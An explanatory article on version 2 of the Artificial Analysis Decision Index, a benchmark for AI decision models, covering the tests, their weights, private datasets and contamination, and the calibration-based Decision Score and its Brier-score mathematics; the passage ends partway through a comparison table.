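# The Artificial Analysis Decision Index, version 2

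## What is a decision model, and why does it have its own benchmark?

The Artificial Analysis Decision Index is a benchmark for decision models, which are AI models that choose from a fixed set of options and give a probability for each, without writing text. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results, released version 2 of the index on 8 November 2026. The new version combines six tests into one score from 0 to 100 that rewards both correct answers and well-judged confidence. In *Introducing the Artificial Analysis Decision Index v2*, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Drex Max v1.1, from Nace AI, scored 73, narrowly ahead of the other decision models.

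Artificial Analysis compares AI models, and the companies that host them, on quality, price and speed. In its report on the state of AI at the end of 2025, it calls itself an independent benchmarking company. It tests the performance of language models hourly, runs public arenas where visitors have cast millions of votes, and sells market research and custom benchmarking to businesses. The Decision Index's page states that Artificial Analysis runs every evaluation itself, so no score comes from a developer's own announcement. The drawback is that one company picks the questions, runs the models and computes the ranking. Private datasets make up 45% of the index, and outsiders cannot rerun that part.

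### One support ticket, three questions

Artificial Analysis explains decision models using the example of a message to a company's support desk. A customer writes that payouts have been failing for three days, that the rent is due tomorrow and that this is unacceptable. A person or a system must decide where to send the message and how quickly.

A developer sends the decision model this text together with three questions, each with its permitted answers. The choice question is which team should get the ticket, the yes/no question is whether the ticket is urgent, and the score question is where the customer's mood falls on an ordered scale. The questions and options in the table below come from the Artificial Analysis example, but the probabilities are invented.

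| Question | Type | What a decision model returns | What is left of a language model's answer after parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team? | Choice | Billing 0.81, Technical 0.14, Account 0.05 | Billing |
| Urgent? | Yes/no | Yes 0.97, No 0.03 | Yes |
| How upset? | Score | Calm 0.01, Frustrated 0.29, Angry 0.70 | Angry |

One call returns all of these numbers. A score question can also return a position on the scale. In *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, the programmer Copes (2026) gives an example reply in which level 1 has a probability of 0.1, level 2 has 0.9, and the score is 1.9, the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities. By the same arithmetic, the customer above would score 0.29 × 1 + 0.70 × 2 = 1.69, where 1 means frustrated and 2 means angry.

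A language model can sort the same ticket. It writes an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), usually in a format the developer specifies. The application then parses the text and checks its format. The last column of the table shows what remains. The developer can also ask for a confidence figure, but the model writes it token by token, like the rest of the answer.

Writing also takes time, and developers pay for the tokens written. Slow answers matter much more in an agent, a program in which a model takes many steps on its own, than in a chat, because each step may have to wait for the one before. *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026), Microsoft's launch post for its own decision model, gives the example of 20 decisions in a row, where adding 100 milliseconds to each makes the user wait two seconds longer. With a language model that needs one to three seconds per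 decision, the same chain would take 20 to 60 seconds.

The usual benchmarks for language models are a poor guide to decision models. Artificial Analysis's main ranking is the Intelligence Index, whose fifth version it described in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026), twelve days before the new Decision Index came out. That version requires models, among other things, to make code changes that a project's maintainer would accept and to carry out 70 scientific research tasks in a computer terminal. A decision model cannot write code, so it would fail such tasks no matter how well it routes tickets, and a buyer could not use the result to judge its routing.

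A decision model also attaches a probability to every option, so a tester can compare those probabilities with the outcomes, which a parsed answer alone doesn't allow. Language models are not excluded from the Decision Index, and Artificial Analysis lists several of them beside the decision models.

### Jev and the models that followed

Decision models are very new. Copes reports that TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco start-up, came out of stealth on 15 September 2026 with $40 million in seed funding and its first public model, Jev. Its founder, Diogo Almeida, had worked at OpenAI on the methods that made language models good at following instructions. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, a post dated 14 September, Almeida (2026) complains that models have been "superhuman at chat for years" while the promised automation has not appeared. He calls Jev a "System One model", after the psychologists'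 term for quick, intuitive judgement as opposed to deliberate reasoning.

Almeida calls the training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others. Developers of language models commonly reward answers that human raters prefer or that a program can verify. Almeida says TypeSafe's method aims for calibrated probabilities, which match how often the model is right. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026), TypeSafe released neither the model's weights nor a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its limits. Jev uses the Transformer, the architecture behind language models, according to 虎嗅网's *刷屏全球的AI 新顶流Jev，一句话都不说，到底怎么玩？* (2026). This Chinese report also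 traces Jev's name to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can lead people to use more of it.

Jev stood out most for its price and speed. It costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, and Almeida says it responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds. He says language models cost $0.20 to $10 per million input tokens and about five times as much for output, and that the leading ones take 3 to 329 seconds to respond. A million requests the size of the one in Copes's example, 210 tokens, would cost about $9 on Jev. Almeida admits that his team generally ran its tests from laptops on the West Coast, where the service also runs, and that he cannot prove the price is unsubsidized.

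"Decision model" soon replaced "System One" as the common name. On 16 September the hosting company Vercel was offering Jev to its customers as a "probabilistic decision model" (*TypeSafe AI's Jev now available on AI Gateway*). Five days later the developer Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, argued that "decision models" was the better term and credited Maggie Appleton with the point. The term describes what such a model is used for, which is any task that comes down to classification, such as spotting spam, suggesting labels or ranking search results. By October Microsoft was calling decision models a new category in AI, and OpenAI and Google have since used "decision" in product names.

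Imitations appeared within days. Developers started more than 3,000 code repositories around Jev in five days, by Botmonster Tech's count. On 20 September Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) already compared 21 systems, among them OpenJev and open-alternative-jev. Willison singles out Kev, whose developer built versions with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters from Qwen 3.5, a family of models with freely downloadable weights.

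One reason for this speed is that a language model already contains most of what a decision model needs. Before it emits a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In principle, a developer can label the options A, B and C, read the probabilities of those three labels and stop there. Getting good probabilities takes more work, but the basic mechanism is old. The term "decision model" therefore describes how a model delivers answers more than it describes an architecture.

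Nikunj Handa, who leads OpenAI's API products, said, for example, that his team saw Jev, recognised the demand and decided to speed up an existing model, GPT-6 Luna, instead of training a new one. His account appears in 凤凰网's *OpenAI给GPT-6装上“快脑”！100毫秒做决策，API全面开放* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the American outlet TechCrunch. Handa said the time for some tasks fell from between one and three seconds to between 100 and 180 milliseconds. OpenAI announced this Decisions API (an interface through which other software calls the model) on 29 September and opened it for public testing on 6 October. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, noted that day that it takes the same three question types as Jev. It also accepts images, which Jev did not, and costs 10 cents per million input tokens against Jev's 4.2. OpenAI made it generally available on 22 October, with *Build more responsive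 apps with the Decisions API* (2026).

Microsoft-Decision-1 came out on 9 October. Smith (2026) reported in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* that Microsoft made it by further training Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, and matched Jev's price to the tenth of a cent. Jaloza says it had the highest accuracy in Microsoft's own comparison, which covered 36 benchmarks and nearly 150,000 questions. The published speed figures differ. Jaloza says it runs 4.5 times faster than the runner-up, Quyet-1.0-Large, while Smith gives Microsoft's claim as 2.5 times faster than a different runner-up, H2O-Lightning-4B.

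Buyers in October therefore had many numbers but little basis for comparing them. Three weeks after Jev's launch, when Bennett (2026) compared models for the software company Arize in *Decision model benchmark*, he had eight to choose from. Outside rankings also disagreed. Jev came first in Benchmark Heaven's table in September, but its newest version came seventh in October in a ranking by the firm AIMultiple, as 凤凰网 reports. A common set of tests, run by one party on all the models, would make them easier to compare.

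*Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) presented Google's decision model three days after version 2 of the index was released. The model can evaluate 1,000 questions in one pass. Microsoft (2026) introduced Microsoft-Decision-1.1, the successor to its earlier model, on 18 November. The charts for version 2.1 of the index now cover models from thirteen companies.

### The claim that Jev "can't hallucinate"

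Almeida also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate". For a language model, hallucinating usually means stating something false as if it were true, such as citing a court case that never took place. If Jev really could not do this, there would be little reason to test decision models for it.

Almeida's evidence supports a narrower claim. He argues that Jev never makes a type error, and that a single counterexample would refute him. The claim is credible because the developer fixes the possible outputs beforehand. If the permitted teams are Billing, Technical and Account, Jev will not return "Refunds", an apology or broken JSON. This is useful to developers who would otherwise have to write code to clean up a language model's answers.

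But Jev can still return "Technical" with a probability of 0.95 when the ticket belongs to Billing. The answer would be valid in form but wrong, and the software would act on it. TypeSafe concedes in its documentation that Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic, as Botmonster Tech points out. Yet if a developer asks whether an invoice is overdue and supplies today's date and the due date, Jev will return a number between 0 and 1. The list of options can also omit the correct answer. If the ticket should have gone to an unlisted fraud team, all of the probability must fall on wrong answers, unless the developer added an option such as "none of these".

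More accurately, the options limit which errors a decision model can make. Artificial Analysis still measures hallucination in these models, reporting a non-hallucination rate on two of the six tests. So the strong form of TypeSafe's claim is wrong, though the guarantee against malformed output holds.

A decision model's wrong answers are in one respect harder to investigate than a language model's, because you can at least ask a language model to justify its answer, even if the justification may be unreliable. Jev returns only a number, and Willison worries about what that number could hide. He had Jev judge each city in the San Francisco Bay Area on the question "Good city?". Cupertino ranked highest and East Palo Alto lowest, but Jev didn't show which features of the cities had affected the scores. He hopes nobody will use the model to rank job applicants.

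### Calibration and thresholds

If some wrong answers are unavoidable, users need to know which answers are likely to be wrong. Almeida points out that a model that succeeds 95% of the time cannot automate a task if nobody can tell when it fails. This is why people are interested in calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In the index, confidence means the probability that a model gives to its chosen option. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of about 0.8, about 80% of them are correct. A model that gets only 60% of such answers right is overconfident.

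Developers use calibration by setting a confidence threshold. Software acts on answers above the threshold and passes the other questions to a person or a stronger model. In Copes's example, a program handles messages from companies that may want to sponsor a newsletter. It sends the price list if the product is a tool for developers and the model gives a probability above 0.9 that the message is a sponsorship inquiry. All other messages wait for a manual reply. Businesses have begun to do this. Biswaroop Palit of the document-storage company Box said in *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) that his company routes business documents with OpenAI's model and sends the lower-confidence cases to reviewers. Box found routing about five times faster at the same accuracy, though on only 30 insurance certificates.

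An example with invented numbers shows why calibration matters. Suppose 1,000 tickets come in, the threshold is 0.9, and the model's confidence is above it on 700 of them, with an average of 0.96. The software routes those 700 and people handle the other 300. If the model is well calibrated, about 28 of the 700 go to the wrong team. If an overconfident model reports the same probabilities but is right on only 85% of the 700, 105 go to the wrong team. That is almost four times as many, and no one could detect the difference from the output.

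The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Let a wrong automatic action cost L and a human check cost r, and assume that the human check always gets the answer right. Acting on an answer with confidence p then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, so acting is cheaper than checking when p is above 1 − r/L. If a misrouted ticket costs $10 and a check costs $1, the threshold should be 0.9. For a command that could do $1,000 of damage, with the same $1 check, it should be 0.999. Because no single threshold suits every user, the index's Decision Score averages over all thresholds.

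Besides being well calibrated, a useful model must give higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so the software must act on all of them or none.

TypeSafe presents calibration as Jev's advantage over language models, which Almeida describes as overconfident and inconsistent even when asked for a confidence estimate. That may be true of many language models, but Benchmark Heaven scored two of them, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, higher than Jev on calibration. Calibration can also vary with the material, so a model whose probabilities are accurate on invoices may be overconfident on angry emails. Vercel therefore advises customers to check Jev's probabilities against labelled examples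 from their own work, and Smith gives businesses the same advice about Microsoft's model.

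## What did version 2 change, and why?

Version 1 of the Decision Index combined four tests, AA-Omniscience-Decision, HLE-MultiChoice, When2Call and WildGuardTest, and each counted for a quarter of the score. Artificial Analysis' German home page, *Unabhängige Analyse von KI*, still listed these four tests on 5 November 2026, three days before version 2 came out. Version 1's launch date is unclear, but the index was probably less than eight weeks old when Artificial Analysis replaced it. None of the articles that the company published between 14 September and 6 October announces a Decision Index, and the term "decision model" only became common after Jev's launch in mid-September. The announcement of version 2 contains no scores from version 1, so readers cannot see from it which models gained from the change.

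| Test | What the model has to do | Version 1 | Version 2 | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Paperclip | Make decisions about documents and extract facts from them | – | 30% | Yes |
| AA-Symmetry | Give the same answer when the wording changes | – | 15% | No |
| EvalSafe-O*NET-AA | Judge workplace documents | – | 15% | No |
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | Recall facts or admit ignorance | 25% | 15% | Yes |
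| HLE-MultiChoice | Answer expert-level academic questions or decline | 25% | 15% | No |
| When2Call | Decide whether and how to use a software tool | 25% | 10% | No |
| WildGuardTest | Recognise harmful content | 25% | – | No |

Version 2 is nearly a new benchmark. Its three new tests carry 60% of the weight, and Artificial Analysis revised two of the three tests it kept. AA-Omniscience-Decision now has ten wordings of its "I don't know" option, and HLE-MultiChoice now has a way to decline, which it lacked in version 1. Only When2Call, which carries 10% of the weight, kept its version number, but it is also scored differently because of the new headline measure.

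### More paperwork, fewer exam questions

Artificial Analysis gives two reasons for the new version: to reflect real-world utility better and to guard against benchmark gaming.

The weights in version 2 reflect how the index defines utility. AA-Omniscience-Decision and HLE-MultiChoice, exam-like tests where a model has to rely on what it learned in training, fell from half of the index to 30%. AA-Paperclip and EvalSafe-O*NET-AA, which both use documents, make up 45%. A business that routes support tickets or checks invoices gives the model the text it needs, and mainly wants to know how well the model reads it.

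The company had already moved its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, in this direction. When it rebuilt the index in January, it dropped knowledge tests that had become too easy and added harder business tests, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase, in which models work through simulated multi-week office projects with thousands of files.

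It is less clear that version 2 is more practical overall. When2Call tests the choice of an action, which is what an agent needs from a decision model, and WildGuardTest tests content moderation. People would pay for a model to do either job, and the two tests made up 50% of version 1. In version 2, the document tests and When2Call make up 55%, so the share of practical tasks has hardly grown. Document tasks have replaced moderation and much of the tool use. That suits a company that processes invoices, but the old weights might have served a developer of agents better. Artificial Analysis does not explain how it chose the individual percentages.

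### Private questions as a defence against gaming

A developer who can download a test's questions and answers can train a model on them. This can also happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where test questions circulate. The model then repeats answers from its training data, and its score no longer measures how well it would do on new questions. Testers call this contamination. Decision models are easy to contaminate because many are small and cheap to retrain, as the quick imitations of Jev showed.

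A little contamination is enough to change the ranking. Suppose a model would average 60 points on a test that counts for 15% of the index, but its developer trained it on a fifth of the questions. If it answers those questions correctly with full confidence, it scores 100 points on each, and its average rises to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68. Its index score then goes up by 15% of 8, or 1.2 points. The top three decision models were within 1 point of each other when version 2 came out.

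The private share of the index rose from 25% to 45%. In version 1, the only private component was AA-Omniscience-Decision, with a weight of 25%. In version 2, the private components are AA-Omniscience-Decision, at 15%, and AA-Paperclip, at 30%. These account for the full 45%, so Artificial Analysis does not count AA-Symmetry as private.

The other 55% is more exposed. HLE-MultiChoice takes its questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a published collection of 2,500 questions vetted by experts. Artificial Analysis adapted EvalSafe-O*NET-AA from a benchmark by TypeSafe, the company behind Jev, so TypeSafe knows the design of that test better than the other competitors do.

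Keeping the test secret has limits too. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives a copy of the questions, though not the answers. A developer can also train on résumés and receipts that resemble those in AA-Paperclip. This is hardly cheating, since customers with similar documents would benefit.

A developer can adapt a model to the scoring without seeing the questions. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) reports that the new model from the start-up Subquadratic improved on HLE-MultiChoice even though its accuracy there fell from 9% to 2%. It attempted only 22% of the questions, down from 50% for its predecessor. This may be a genuine improvement, because a model that cannot answer should decline. But it came from a change in when the model answers, which keeping the questions secret would not have prevented.

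### What secrecy costs outsiders

Nobody outside Artificial Analysis can check whether the private questions are clear, the reference answers are right, or the invoices look like those of a real business. In October it corrected ambiguous or wrong questions in AA-Omniscience, the larger test from which it adapted AA-Omniscience-Decision.

Even rare errors in the reference answers would matter on AA-Paperclip, because a model passes a document only if all 15 of its answers are right. If one reference answer in 200 were wrong, at random, about 7% of the documents (1 − 0.995¹⁵) would contain at least one error, and a perfect model would fail them. The true share is probably not much higher, since the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 passes 92% of the documents. Unless it made the same mistakes as whoever wrote the reference answers, at most 8% of the documents can contain an error. An outsider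 cannot narrow this down further from the published results.

A public sample is a partial remedy. Artificial Analysis has released one for AA-Omniscience, adjusted so that accuracy and hallucination rates are consistent with those on the private questions. Outsiders can read the sample and judge its quality. It also helps expose cheating, because a model trained on the sample would score noticeably better on it than on the private set.

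The Intelligence Index relies even more on secrecy. In its fifth version, tests with "private test sets or held-out answers" make up 60% of the weight. This description is broader than "private datasets", since a tester can publish the questions and hold back only the answers, so the 60% and the 45% may not be strictly comparable.

Who holds the questions also differs. By the published weights, half of the private 60% comes from two tests that Artificial Analysis developed itself, AA-Briefcase (15%) and AA-Omniscience (15%). The other half comes from FrontierCode (15%), developed by the AI company Cognition; CritPt (10%), by a group of physics researchers; and AutomationBench (5%), by the software company Zapier. In the Decision Index, Artificial Analysis owns all of the private questions and does all of the scoring, so an error or bias in its private data would be harder for anyone else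 to notice.

### WildGuardTest and saturation

Artificial Analysis removed only one test in version 2, WildGuardTest, citing its "high saturation". Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released the test in 2024. It contains chatbot prompts and replies that human annotators labeled. A model can be asked whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, or whether the chatbot refused.

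A test is saturated when nearly all models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. If every model scored between 96 and 98 on WildGuardTest, the test could make a difference of at most half a point between two models' version 1 scores, even though it counted for a quarter of the index, as much as any other test. Luck also starts to matter more than ability. On a test with 1,700 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 97% will usually score between about 96.2% and 97.8%, so a model at 96.5% and another at 97.5% may be equally good. Some of the last few mistakes may also be errors in the labels. The scores in these examples are invented because Artificial Analysis did not publish any WildGuardTest results with its announcement, so readers cannot use the announcement to check that the test was saturated.

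Artificial Analysis might have kept moderation in the Decision Index by using only the harder cases in WildGuardTest, if enough difficult and correctly labelled ones were left. In September, it removed GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, from the Intelligence Index because models had saturated it. In October, it shortened CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, instead of removing it. It discarded the 30 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts and kept the other 40.

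Models can saturate a test without solving the underlying problem. A filter that is right about 97% of messages still makes 30,000 mistakes in a million. Filtering is also an obvious job for a decision model, since it requires huge numbers of small classifications at low cost. Companies were already considering it by early October, when *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compared the safety performance, cost and speed of Jev and the software company Red Hat's guardrails, which filter a language model's inputs and outputs. Version 2 doesn't help buyers who want a model for this job, because none of its six tests deals with harmful content.

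According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), the company's newer Safety Index measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines five tests, which do not include WildGuardTest. The index does not fill the gap, because refusing a request is a different skill from flagging one sent to another model. Decision models also cannot be tested on refusals, since they write no text.

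### Version 2.1

Artificial Analysis soon revised the index again. Liquid AI's *d1.2* (2026), a launch post for two decision models, cites version 2.1 on 16 November, eight days after version 2 came out. By contrast, Artificial Analysis said in September that it had held back updates to the Intelligence Index to keep it stable while companies were launching major models.

The new version has the same six tests and weights. The visible difference is that Artificial Analysis now lists AA-Symmetry as v1.1, the number AA-Omniscience-Decision and HLE-MultiChoice already had in version 2. The index's description does not explain what changed in AA-Symmetry or why.

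The change seems to have lowered at least some scores. When version 2 launched, Mammoth 27B scored 96 on AA-Symmetry and Elephant 9B scored 93. On 7 December the highest score on the revised test was 92, by Subquadratic's Snap 1.3. If Mammoth 27B is still on the leaderboard, it must have lost at least 4 points on this test, which would lower its index score by 0.6 points. Other models' scores may have barely changed. Le Fil IA's *Liquid AI lance d1.2 et d1.2-ultra, des modèles de décision omnimodaux* (2026), a machine-written French summary, gives Drex Max v1.1 and GLiDE v1.2 73 points each on version 2.1, the same as on version 2.

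Scores from versions 2 and 2.1 should not be compared directly, because even half a point matters when the leaders are a point apart. For example, Snap 1.3, a decision model, scored 77 on version 2.1, and Claude Haiku 5.5, the best language model in the launch results, scored 77 on version 2. Snap may have caught up with the language models, but we would need Haiku's score on version 2.1 to know.

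Comparing version 1 with version 2 makes even less sense, because so little of the old index survives. Changing the tests in an index can substantially change the gaps between models. On the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5.

A revision does not affect all models equally, so subtracting a fixed number of points from the old scores would not solve the problem. After the October revision of AA-Omniscience, scores were 2 points lower on average, but the median change was only 0.6, so some models must have lost far more than the typical one. Raschka, who republishes Intelligence Index results in an online gallery of language models, warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. His gallery therefore stores the date of each data pull, and his software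 checks the index version before it updates a score.

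## How does the Decision Score combine correctness and confidence?

The Decision Score gives each question between 0 and 100 points, depending on whether the model's chosen answer is right and how much probability the model gave it. Five of the six tests in the index use this score, and they carry 85% of the weight. The sixth, AA-Symmetry, has a measure of its own. Artificial Analysis calculates the score for one question as

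50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

where p is the probability of the chosen answer, and c is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Four cases show how it behaves.

| Chosen answer | Confidence, p | Squared gap, (p − c)² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 99.5 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.16 | 92 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.81 | 9.5 |

Correctness matters most, since a right answer scores at least 50 and a wrong one at most 50. Confidence moves the score within each half, by different amounts for right and wrong answers. Raising the confidence from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 7.5 points if the answer is right and subtracts 22.5 if it is wrong, so the higher confidence raises the average score only if more than 75% of such answers are right.

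### The Brier score

The squared gap in the formula comes from weather forecasting. In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed judging forecasts by the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. This average is called the Brier score, and lower is better. In the Decision Index, the model forecasts whether its chosen answer is right.

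Over a whole test, the average of c is the model's accuracy and the average of (p − c)² is its Brier score. The average Decision Score is therefore 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score). One percentage point of accuracy adds half a point to the average Decision Score, and so does a reduction of 0.01 in the Brier score.

Two models on AA-Paperclip, the document test, show the trade-off. Clef, from the network company Cloudflare, passes 36% of the documents and has a Brier score of 0.27. Celeris-1.1 Decision passes only 24% but has a Brier score of 0.15. (For this test, p is the model's joint confidence in all 15 answers about a document.) The results are:

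- Clef: 50 × (1 + 0.36 − 0.27) = 54.5
- Celeris-1.1 Decision: 50 × (1 + 0.24 − 0.15) = 54.5

The two models' results are equal or very nearly equal, though rounding in the published figures could shift each one by up to half a point.

Artificial Analysis attributes this to better calibration in Celeris. That is only part of the reason, because a model that is usually wrong can get a low Brier score just by reporting low confidence. If each model had given every document a confidence equal to its own pass rate, a, its Brier score would have been a × (1 − a), which is 0.23 for Clef and 0.18 for Celeris. So about 0.05 of the 0.12 gap between their Brier scores would exist even if neither model could tell its good answers from its bad ones.

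Clef's Brier score of 0.27 is worse than its baseline, the 0.23 it would get by giving every document a confidence of 0.36. Using that constant confidence would raise its Decision Score on this test from 54.5 to about 56.5. Celeris does better than its own baseline, so its confidence carries some information about which documents it got right.

Confidence also affects the order at the top of the index. GLiDE v1.2 leads Drex Max v1.1 by 60 to 58 on the headline metrics, which ignore confidence, but Drex Max scores slightly higher on the index. Subquadratic's more recent Snap 1.3 improved on its predecessor's headline metrics (from 59 to 64) and Brier score (from 0.17 to 0.14), according to Artificial Analysis. By the formula, these changes should add 50 × (0.05 + 0.03) = 4 points, and the index score rose from 73 to 77. However, the formula is exact only within a single test. Applied to Snap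 1.3's overall figures, it gives 75 rather than 77, because the index also includes the Symmetry Score and the headline metrics are not all plain accuracy.

The Decision Score doesn't depend on how a model divides probability among the answers it didn't choose. If a support ticket belongs to Billing and a model chooses Technical with a probability of 0.6, it scores 32 whether it gave Billing 0.38 or 0.02. This makes no difference to software that acts only on the top answer, but it would matter to a company that shows its staff the two most likely teams. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) proposes a score that uses the probabilities of all the options and treats a confident wrong answer differently from an "I don't know". On half of the 12 benchmarks adapted for it, all six language models tested had negative scores, which the paper interprets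 as a significant tendency to hallucinate.

### An average over all thresholds

Artificial Analysis justifies the formula by pointing to how businesses use confidence thresholds. The Decision Score is the payoff from acting when confidence is above the threshold and passing the question on when it is below, averaged over every possible threshold.

L is again the cost of a wrong automatic action, and r is the cost of a check. Acting without a check saves r if the answer is right and loses L − r if it is wrong. The best threshold t is 1 − r/L, so in units of L, acting pays 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. Both payoffs can be written as c − t, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Passing the question on pays 0. With the $10 misrouted ticket and the $1 check, t is 0.9, so acting on a right answer pays 0.1, the $1 saved on the check, and acting on a wrong one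 pays −0.9, a net loss of $9.

An answer with confidence p triggers an action at every threshold from 0 to p and at none above p. Adding up c − t over the thresholds from 0 to p, which mathematically is an integral, gives

cp − p²/2

This total ranges from −½, for a wrong answer with full confidence, to ½, for a right answer with full confidence. The Decision Score is the total multiplied by 100, plus 50, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 100. The two formulas agree because c is always 0 or 1, so c² equals c, and both expand to 50 + 100cp − 50p². For example, a right answer with confidence 0.6 has a total of 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.42 and a score of 50 + 42 = 92, as in the table.

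This also explains why subtracting a Brier score from an accuracy makes sense. With perfect confidence, software would act on every right answer at every threshold and never on a wrong one, earning ½ for each right answer. Accuracy measures this maximum. With imperfect confidence, the software earns (p − c)²/2 less per question, because it passes on some right answers and acts on some wrong ones.

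*Technical Note* (2011) considers programs that sort cases into two classes, which in the Decision Index are right and wrong answers. It states that if every ratio between the losses from the two kinds of error is equally likely, the expected loss is the Brier score. This result is much older than decision models. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) traces it to a derivation from 1966 and an interpretation from 1989.

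The result depends on users setting the threshold that suits their costs. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that when the threshold is unrelated to the costs, the expected loss rises from the average squared gap to the average gap, so a right answer at 0.6 counts as a loss of 0.4 instead of 0.16. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, a guide written with Hamel Husain, Saha (2026) noticed people leaving the threshold at its default of 0.5 without checking that it suited their task. With the $10 error and the $1 check, software with that setting would act on an answer with confidence 0.6. Even if the model is well calibrated, acting has an expected cost of $4, compared with $1 for a check.

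### Why accurate confidence earns the most

A scoring rule can tempt developers to make their models exaggerate or understate confidence. The Decision Score doesn't. Suppose an answer has a chance q of being right and the model reports a confidence of p. The squared gap is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is q − 2pq + p². Putting this into the formula gives an expected score of

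50 × (1 + 2pq − p²) = 50 × (1 + q² − (p − q)²)

Only the last term depends on how well p matches q, and it is smallest when the two are equal. A model therefore gets the best possible expected score, 50 × (1 + q²), by reporting exactly q. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 68 points at a confidence of 0.6, but 63.5 at a confidence of either 0.3 or 0.9.

Because 50 × (1 + q²) rises with q, a model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. On the Brier score alone, it could get a perfect score by choosing an answer certain to be wrong and giving it a confidence of 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression, c − (p − c)², as a reward for training language models and proves that this trick fails. The answer certain to be wrong earns a reward of 0, while any other answer with accurate confidence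 earns q² on average.

Their proof does not work for every scoring rule. The best-known alternative to the Brier score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If log loss replaced the squared gap, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a confidence of 0.5 would earn an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, would still earn 0, so a model would do better to be wrong on purpose. Damani and colleagues show that the problem arises because log loss has no upper limit, whereas the squared gap cannot exceed 1.

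They also tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, using questions that require facts from several paragraphs. After training for correctness alone, the model got 63.0% right with a Brier score of 0.37. With the combined reward, it got slightly fewer right, 62.1%, but had a better Brier score of 0.21. The two versions would have Decision Scores of 63 and about 70.5, respectively. The gap is larger on six datasets that neither version had trained on, where the same arithmetic gives about 54 and 68.

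Developers can therefore train models directly for the Decision Index's headline measure, and researchers still use rewards of this kind. *RL-ARC* (2026) also combines correctness with the Brier score to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Training for the measure is much less worrying than training on the test questions, because a model that learns to report accurate confidence on varied material is also more useful to customers.

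### Why 50 is the practical floor

A model that is only guessing can still score about 50 if its confidence is low enough. At a confidence of p = 0, the score is exactly 50 whether or not the answer is right. A company would also score 50 by ignoring the model and passing every question on.

The floor is a little higher on an ordinary multiple-choice question. The chosen answer is the option with the highest probability. With K equally likely options, p is 1/K and the expected score is 50 × (1 + 1/K²), which is 62.5 for two options, 53.1 for four and 50.5 for ten. If a test offers "I don't know", any probability assigned to that option lowers p and brings the score closer to 50. On AA-Paperclip, blind guessing would almost never get all 15 answers right, so the floor is practically 50.

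The upper half of the scale is therefore the part that matters. A Decision Score of 75 is halfway between no knowledge (50) and perfection (100), and the 54.5 that Clef and Celeris share on AA-Paperclip is only 9% of the way up. Clef passes 36% of the documents and Celeris 24%, though people used to accuracy figures may read 54.5 as meaning that the models handle about half of them correctly.

An overconfident model can score below 50. This happens when its Brier score is higher than its accuracy, which means that users who relied on it would lose on average across all thresholds. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the small Qwen model got 39.7% of the questions right before any extra training, with a Brier score of 0.53, which would give it about 43 points.

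### Users whose mistakes are expensive

The Decision Score weights all confidence thresholds equally, although no real user has every threshold. Equal weighting suits a general ranking, but it makes the score less informative about the high thresholds that matter when errors do serious harm. For example, a right answer scores 99.5 at a confidence of 0.9 and 100 at a confidence of 1. For a user with a threshold of 0.95, the software can use the answer given at a confidence of 1, but a person has to check the one given at 0.9.

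The ranking can even put the worse model first, as an example with invented numbers shows. Model A is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. Model B gives 78% of its answers a confidence of 1, and all of those are right. On the rest, it guesses among four options with a confidence of 0.25. For a company where an error costs $1,000 and a check costs $50, the threshold is 0.95.

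| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 83.5% |
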